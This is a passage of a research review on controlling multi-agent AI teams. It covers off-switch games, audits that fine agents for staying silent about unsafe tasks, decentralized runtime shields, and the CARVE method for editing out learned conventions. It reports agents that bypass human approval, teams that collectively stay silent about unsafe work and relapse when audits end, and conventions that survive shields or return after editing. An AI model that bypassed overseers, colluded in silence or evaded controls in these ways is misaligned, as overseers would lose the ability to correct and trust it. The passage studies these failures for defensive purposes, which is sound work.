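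Even when an assistant bypasses people only if they benefit, Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case a higher payoff may not justify the loss of control. Their results describe the best possible play in a single round where approval carries no penalty. They don't show that a learning agent would find these policies, but a neutral learning rule wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Removing interrupted steps keeps the operator's actions from distorting what the agents learn, but this assistant bypasses the person because of what it knows.

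Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the game to many rounds and requires the assistant to remain correctable in every round before a shutdown. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting and asking, and learns from its rewards when to ask. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) places the off-switch game in a framework for several agents and allows for a person who may act irrationally. None of these papers appears to provide a guarantee for several agents that learn at the same time, each with a partial view, while an overseer interrupts some of them.

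## Can audits, blocks or edits change what a team has learned?

Interrupting an agent doesn't undo a convention that its team has already learned. An overseer has three main options for trying to end one. Audits with fines make the convention less rewarding, so further training may lead the team away from it. They can only work on agents that are still learning, since a fine doesn't change a frozen policy. A block stops the agents from carrying out the convention, and an edit changes their policies directly. Researchers have tested all three, but only on small simulated teams.

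### Why a silent team can stay silent

Casheekar and Tangirala study audits in a game about reporting. Every task has several witnesses, and any one of them can stop it by reporting. If all stay silent, the task completes and the team earns the task's benefit, even if the task was unsafe. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. An agent's deterrence is its expected fine plus anything else it loses by staying silent.

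Suppose every task has k witnesses and all the agents share one policy, under which each stays silent with probability p, independently of the others. A task then completes with probability pᵏ. If B is the total benefit of the tasks and D the agents' total deterrence, the expected reward is

J(p) = Bpᵏ − Dp

Universal silence (p = 1) earns B − D and universal reporting (p = 0) earns nothing, so reporting is better if D is greater than B. But an agent that learns by gradient ascent follows the slope of the reward, which is

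J′(p) = kBpᵏ⁻¹ − D

At p = 1 the slope is kB − D, which is positive if D lies between B and kB. A team that reports very rarely then earns less than one that never reports, and learning moves it back toward silence. Silence is then a local maximum, even though reporting would earn more.

The factor k appears because any one witness can stop the task when everyone else is silent. In a single task with B = 1, four witnesses and D = 1.5, each witness has a deterrence of 0.375. The team loses 1 whether one witness reports or all four do, but it saves only 0.375 with one report and 1.5 with four.

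| Probability of silence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.61 |
| 0.72 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0 |

The slope is zero where p = (D/kB)^(1/(k−1)), which here is the cube root of 0.375, or about 0.72. Learning leads to silence from any starting value of p above this and to reporting from any value below it. The team is much like two agents in the matching game who have settled on the worse of two matches, where neither can improve the result alone.

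The auditor could raise D above kB, which is 4 in this example. Another solution, which works without raising D, is for all the agents to act on one shared random draw, so that they either all report or all stay silent. A task then completes with probability p instead of pᵏ, and the expected reward becomes (B − D)p. In the example this is −0.5p, so every step towards reporting raises the expected reward.

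The timing of the fine also matters. In another of Casheekar and Tangirala's examples, two witnesses share a task with a benefit of 1 and total expected fines of 1.5, and each stays silent with probability p. If the fine is for silence, the reward is p² − 1.5p, and a team that starts with p above 0.75 goes back to silence. If the auditor charges the same fine only when the task completes, the reward is −0.5p², and the team learns to report from any starting point between 0 and 1. Casheekar and Tangirala don't show that this works with several tasks or when silence has other costs.

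### An audit condition that works group by group

The auditor may also be able to choose which agents share a policy. Casheekar and Tangirala give a test, which they call a certificate, for whether a set of audits will teach every group of agents to report. It has three steps:

1. For each group, add up the benefits of all the tasks its members witness, counting a task once for each witness in the group. This total is the most that silence could be worth to the group.
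2. Find a group whose total deterrence is greater than this. It will learn to report whatever the other groups do, so remove it, along with every task its members witness.
3. Recalculate the totals for the remaining groups and repeat.

The audits pass if every group can be removed. Casheekar and Tangirala prove that exact gradient updates then lead to universal reporting, as long as no agent starts out certain to report or certain to stay silent. If the audits fail, a team that starts close enough to silence won't reach universal reporting, except in borderline cases.

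In the example with four witnesses, suppose each has its own policy. The auditor could give the first witness a deterrence of 1.2 and the other three 0.1 each, again for a total of 1.5. The first can be removed because 1.2 exceeds the task's benefit of 1. Once the task is gone, the others gain nothing from silence, so 0.1 is enough for each of them. If the auditor divided the 1.5 equally, each witness would have 0.375 and the audits would fail. If all four shared a policy, the task would count four times and the total would have to exceed 4.

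### What happened when teams trained under audits

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this on 24 arrangements of 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task, and ran each arrangement twice. The teams first trained without audits until each agent reported only about once in 80,000 decisions, then continued training with audits. Half of the situations were legitimate, so the agents had to learn when to report. A run counted as a full recovery if the team completed fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe tasks and at least 90 per cent of legitimate ones.

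| How the agents shared networks | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses of the same task always in separate networks | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| Networks of the same sizes, with agents assigned at random | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| One network for all, independent draws | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One network for all, one common draw | Below 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses therefore reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with random assignment (95 per cent confidence interval: 21 to 45 points). Part of this advantage came from the audits, which Casheekar and Tangirala had designed for the separated groups. When they designed new audits for the random groups, the difference fell to 26 points. When they also doubled both budgets, it fell to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

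The audits passed the test in all 24 arrangements with separated witnesses, but most of those runs didn't fully recover. The theorem assumes that agents know the exact slope of the reward, but these agents had to estimate it from samples. At the start, a typical batch of 512 episodes had an 82 per cent chance of containing no report on unsafe work, in which case the agents had no example of what a report would earn. In a subset of the runs, training for four times as long raised full recoveries from 8 to 14 out of 24.

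The common draw worked every time, but it also changed how the agents explored and how large their updates were, so the shape of the reward may not be the only reason it worked. It would also be awkward in practice, because a team with safe and unsafe tasks at the same time could only stop all of them or none.

How the auditor divided a fixed budget among the agents made a large difference, even when total deterrence was the same. In a second set of 24 arrangements, the agents still completed 57 per cent of unsafe tasks under audits designed to pass the test, compared with 99.98 per cent under equal audits of every agent.

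To design such audits, the auditor must know which situations are unsafe, who witnesses each task and which agents share a policy. The auditor must also be able to verify that an agent stayed silent. When the auditor had the wrong witnesses for 10 per cent of the tasks, unsafe completions with separated witnesses rose from 51 to 66 per cent.

### If the audits end

The fines disappear when the audits stop, but the reward for completing unsafe tasks remains. Casheekar and Tangirala didn't test what happens next, but their formula gives some indication. In the example with four witnesses, suppose silence still carries other penalties totaling 0.5. The dividing point falls from 0.72 to 0.5. A team that nearly always reports would keep reporting, because an agent that goes silent alone is penalized without saving the task. A team that had only partly recovered and was still silent more than half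 the time would drift back to silence.

If silence carries no other penalty, the reward without audits is p⁴. Its slope is positive for every p above 0, so even a team that nearly always reports would slowly unlearn reporting. With a common draw, the reward would be (1 − 0.5)p, which rises with p from any starting point, so relapse would also be easy. The arrangement that recovered most reliably would therefore give the least protection once the audits ended.

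The effect that keeps a reporting team from relapsing can also make it report too much. In one experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala reset the agents so that they stayed silent only 75 per cent of the time, then trained them with audits. With eight witnesses per task, most runs ended with the agents stopping legitimate tasks as well.

### How a block works without communication

A runtime shield is a program that stops agents from taking unsafe actions. One kind removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Another replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one, and the agent may receive a penalty for the unsafe proposal.

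Designers compute a shield from a model of the environment. They treat safety as a game against the environment, and the shield permits an action only if the team can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does. A shield for a car heading for a cliff would therefore make it brake well before the edge.

With several agents, the simplest shield checks their joint action, which requires every agent to communicate with it at every step. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) explains that the computation needed to build such a shield also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

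*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into one local shield per agent, with no communication between them. Each local shield has a list of permitted actions. Every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, and each shield must be able to track the situation without seeing the other agents' actions.

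Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add further actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if all the new combinations meet both conditions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example of what this can exclude. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. A central shield can permit the other three combinations. Starting from two 0s, the algorithm can let the first agent choose 1 as well, but it must then refuse the second agent's 1. If the team's reward is highest when only the second agent chooses 1, the local shields rule out the team's best safe choice.

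Adalat and colleagues deal with this by preparing several sets of promises, such as "the second agent always chooses 0", and proving that each set is safe as a whole. During training, a separate learning program picks the set under which the team gets the most reward.

Melcer and colleagues tested their local shields on four maps where two agents had to swap places without colliding. The local shields permitted an average of 22.07 joint actions per shield state, compared with 23.30 for the central shield. There were no collisions, and the agents earned about as much reward as those with a central shield or none. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment, and Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions with subtle but serious bugs before they had one.

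### Shields for agents that see different things

The 2022 method requires every agent to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) relaxes this requirement. One of its examples is close to the matching game. Agents A and B must make the same choice in one state and different choices in another, and only A can tell which state they are in. A shield that fixes B's choice at 0 works, because A can match it or differ from it as required. Fixing A's choice instead fails, because B would have to know the state to respond correctly.

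No algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable local shields exist. The 2024 method searches for a workable combination and sometimes finds none, even though one may exist.

Even when local shields do exist, a narrow view can make them restrictive. In one test, two agents could see only the neighbouring squares unless they switched on a flashlight, which then had to recharge. On a small grid with a recharge time of five steps, the average rewards were:

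| Shield | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Local shields without memory | −20.6 |
| Local shields that remember one step | 56.0 |
| Central shield | 81.6 |
| None | 83.5, with about 5 violations per 100 episodes |

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different kind of local shield. Two agents on a grid of 16 squares chose at random among the permitted actions. With the less restrictive shield, they never collided, however little they could see. Both reached their targets in 93 per cent of runs when they could see two squares in each direction, 91 per cent when they could see one, and only 30 per cent when they could see none. In that last case, the shield had no safe action to offer in 33 per cent of runs.

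Local shields may have an advantage while agents are still learning. A central shield can allow an action at one moment and block it the next because of something the agent can't see, and Melcer and colleagues suggest that this may look like non-stationarity to the agent. A local shield's decisions depend only on what its own agent observes, which may help explain why agents with local shields often did about as well as those with a central one.

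### Blocking a convention the team already has

Melcer and colleagues' agents trained with their shields from the start, so they could learn to work within the restrictions. Adapting is harder for a team that learned its convention before the shield was added. Suppose both agents in the matching game always choose 0, and the overseer forbids that combination. One valid pair of local shields allows A to choose only 1 and lets B choose either action. If the policies are frozen, A's shield forces A to choose 1 while B keeps choosing 0, and the reward falls from 1 to 0. If B is still learning, it can discover that choosing 1 now earns the reward.

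Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, observed a loss of this kind among robots in a simulated passage. The robots had learned that one should wait or block the way while another went through. The researchers judged success by the worst-case rate, the share of episodes in which the convention appeared under the most favourable of several test conditions. A shield that intercepted actions just before they completed the convention reduced this rate from 0.755 to 0.341, and the average return fell from 47.5 to 29.6.

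The robots' policies had not changed, so the robots kept proposing the same manoeuvre near the passage and the shield kept intervening. In the worst case, the shield also failed to block the convention in about a third of episodes, so it was weaker than a shield with a proof of safety.

### Editing the convention out

Wu and colleagues' alternative is an editing method called CARVE. The overseer first describes the convention as a pattern of events, such as "one agent blocks the door, and a different agent passes through it within a few steps". The description doesn't name particular agents, since the same convention could otherwise continue with the roles reversed. A small program then follows each episode and detects when the pattern is complete. The method has four stages:

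1. **Find the responsible decisions.** CARVE estimates how likely the convention is to follow from each joint action. It replaces some of the agents' actions with plausible alternatives and uses a version of the Shapley value to measure how much each agent's action raised the risk. It also looks for pairs of actions that are riskier together than separately.
2. **Choose what to change.** It looks for changes to the policy networks that strongly affect those decisions and have little effect on behaviour the overseer wants to keep. By default, it may alter only 12 per cent of the parameters.
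3. **Teach a replacement.** A central teacher, which can see the whole situation, shifts the team's choices towards joint actions that earn a high return without completing the convention. Each agent then learns to imitate its own part.
4. **Test the result.** CARVE tries to bring the convention back with new starting positions, different partners and exchanged roles. If the edited policies pass, they replace the old ones, and nothing has to monitor the agents during deployment.

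The third stage matters because a team needs some new way to coordinate. The teacher gives each joint action a weight of

π₀ × exp(βV − λF)

where π₀ is the probability of that action under the old policies, V the return it leads to and F the probability that it completes the convention. The constants β and λ set how much return and risk count.

In the matching game, much of a forbidden convention can come back if each agent imitates only its own part of the teacher's joint policy. Suppose each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.9, and the overseer wants to stop both from choosing 0 together. With Wu and colleagues' default settings, β = 1 and λ = 8, the teacher has both agents choosing 0 in only 0.4 per cent of rounds, but choosing differently in 87 per cent, because the old policies rarely produced two 1s. Each agent's part is then to choose 0 about 44 per cent of the time. If the agents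 copy this independently, both choose 0 in 19 per cent of rounds. Raising β to 5 would largely fix this, since the teacher would then mostly choose two 1s.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when agents imitate the teacher separately, the connection between their choices can be lost. The edited agents' worst-case rate was higher than the teacher's in one of three tasks, slightly lower in another and about the same in the third.

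### How well the edits worked

In the passage task, CARVE reduced the worst-case rate to 0.340, almost the same as the shield's 0.341. Its advantage was a higher return of 158.2, more than three times that of the original policies. But four other methods that continued training the policies also raised the return, to between 103 and 144. The original team had evidently not finished learning the task, so much of the gain probably came from extra training of any kind.

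The results on the five main benchmarks were as follows. Utility is the share of the original performance that remained, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Worst-case rate, original | Worst-case rate, shield | Worst-case rate, CARVE | Utility, shield | Utility, CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: soldiers attack the same enemy | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.941 |
| Overcooked: one player cooks, the other delivers | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.542 |
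| Flocking: one robot leads the group | 0.793 | 0.480 | 0.222 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Warehouse: one robot carries, the other yields | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Foraging: a fixed pair collects food together | 0.792 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.938 |

In three of the tasks, the shield eliminated the convention but the team earned nothing. An overseer who measured only the forbidden behaviour would have counted these as complete successes. CARVE also eliminated the convention in those tasks, and the teams could still do their work. But in Overcooked the team lost almost half its utility, perhaps because dividing the cooking and delivery was a good way to do the task. In StarCraft, neither method reduced the worst-case rate below 0.500.

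The comparison puts shields at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues added their shield to finished policies, whereas CARVE's agents received further training. A fairer test would let the agents train under the shield, as Melcer and colleagues' agents did.

CARVE also left a substantial part of the convention in place in stronger tests on three robot tasks, including the passage. Its rates were between 0.28 and 0.36 with exchanged roles or unfamiliar starting conditions, compared with 0.51 to 0.80 for the original policies. An overseer who regards the convention as dangerous could hardly accept even the lower rates.

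### What the overseer must see, and what comes back

The three interventions need different information, and most of it has to be available before the intervention begins.

| | Audits | Shields | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Which work is unsafe, who witnesses it and which agents share a policy | An accurate model of the environment and an exact safety rule | An exact description of the convention, the policies themselves and a simulator |
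| Needed while the agents work | Proof of whether an audited agent stayed silent | Enough local information for each shield to follow the situation | Nothing, if the policies stay frozen |
| Effect on the policies | Gradual, through further training | None, unless the agents train with the shield | Direct |
| If the intervention ends | A team may keep reporting or return to silence | A frozen team resumes the convention at once | The edit remains, but later training can undo it |

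Neither a shield nor an edit can give agents information they don't have. Wu and colleagues prove this for a case in which two situations look identical to every agent but require entirely different joint actions. Whatever their policies, the agents will act wrongly at least half the time in one of the two situations. The same would be true in Melcer and colleagues' example if A, like B, could not tell the two states apart. The overseer would have to give the agents better observations or a way to communicate.

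If, during training, a shield removes unsafe actions before agents choose, the agents never find out what those actions lead to and may try them as soon as the shield is gone. Penalizing agents for proposing unsafe actions could teach them to stop. Melcer and colleagues used such penalties, but they tested each team with the same shield it had trained with, so their results don't show whether agents would still avoid unsafe actions without it.

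Wu and colleagues warn that an edited team may also relearn its old convention if that convention is still the only best strategy under the original reward and training continues without restrictions. Suppose that in the matching game two 0s earn 1, two 1s earn 0.5, and an edit has moved the team from choosing 0 toward choosing 1. If each agent now chooses 0 less than a third of the time, choosing 1 pays more and the edit will probably last. If each agent chooses 0 more than a third of the time, choosing 0 pays more and the agents will return to the old convention. So an edit that reduces a convention without nearly eliminating it may be only temporary.

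Relearning of this kind isn't a problem for teams of language models with frozen weights until somebody trains them again. The harder requirement is probably an exact description of the convention. A program can easily detect that a robot has blocked a door, but it may not recognise an agreement that agents can express in many different words. If the agents keep learning, the overseer would have to repeat CARVE's final tests after later updates, or change the reward so that it no longer favours the old convention.
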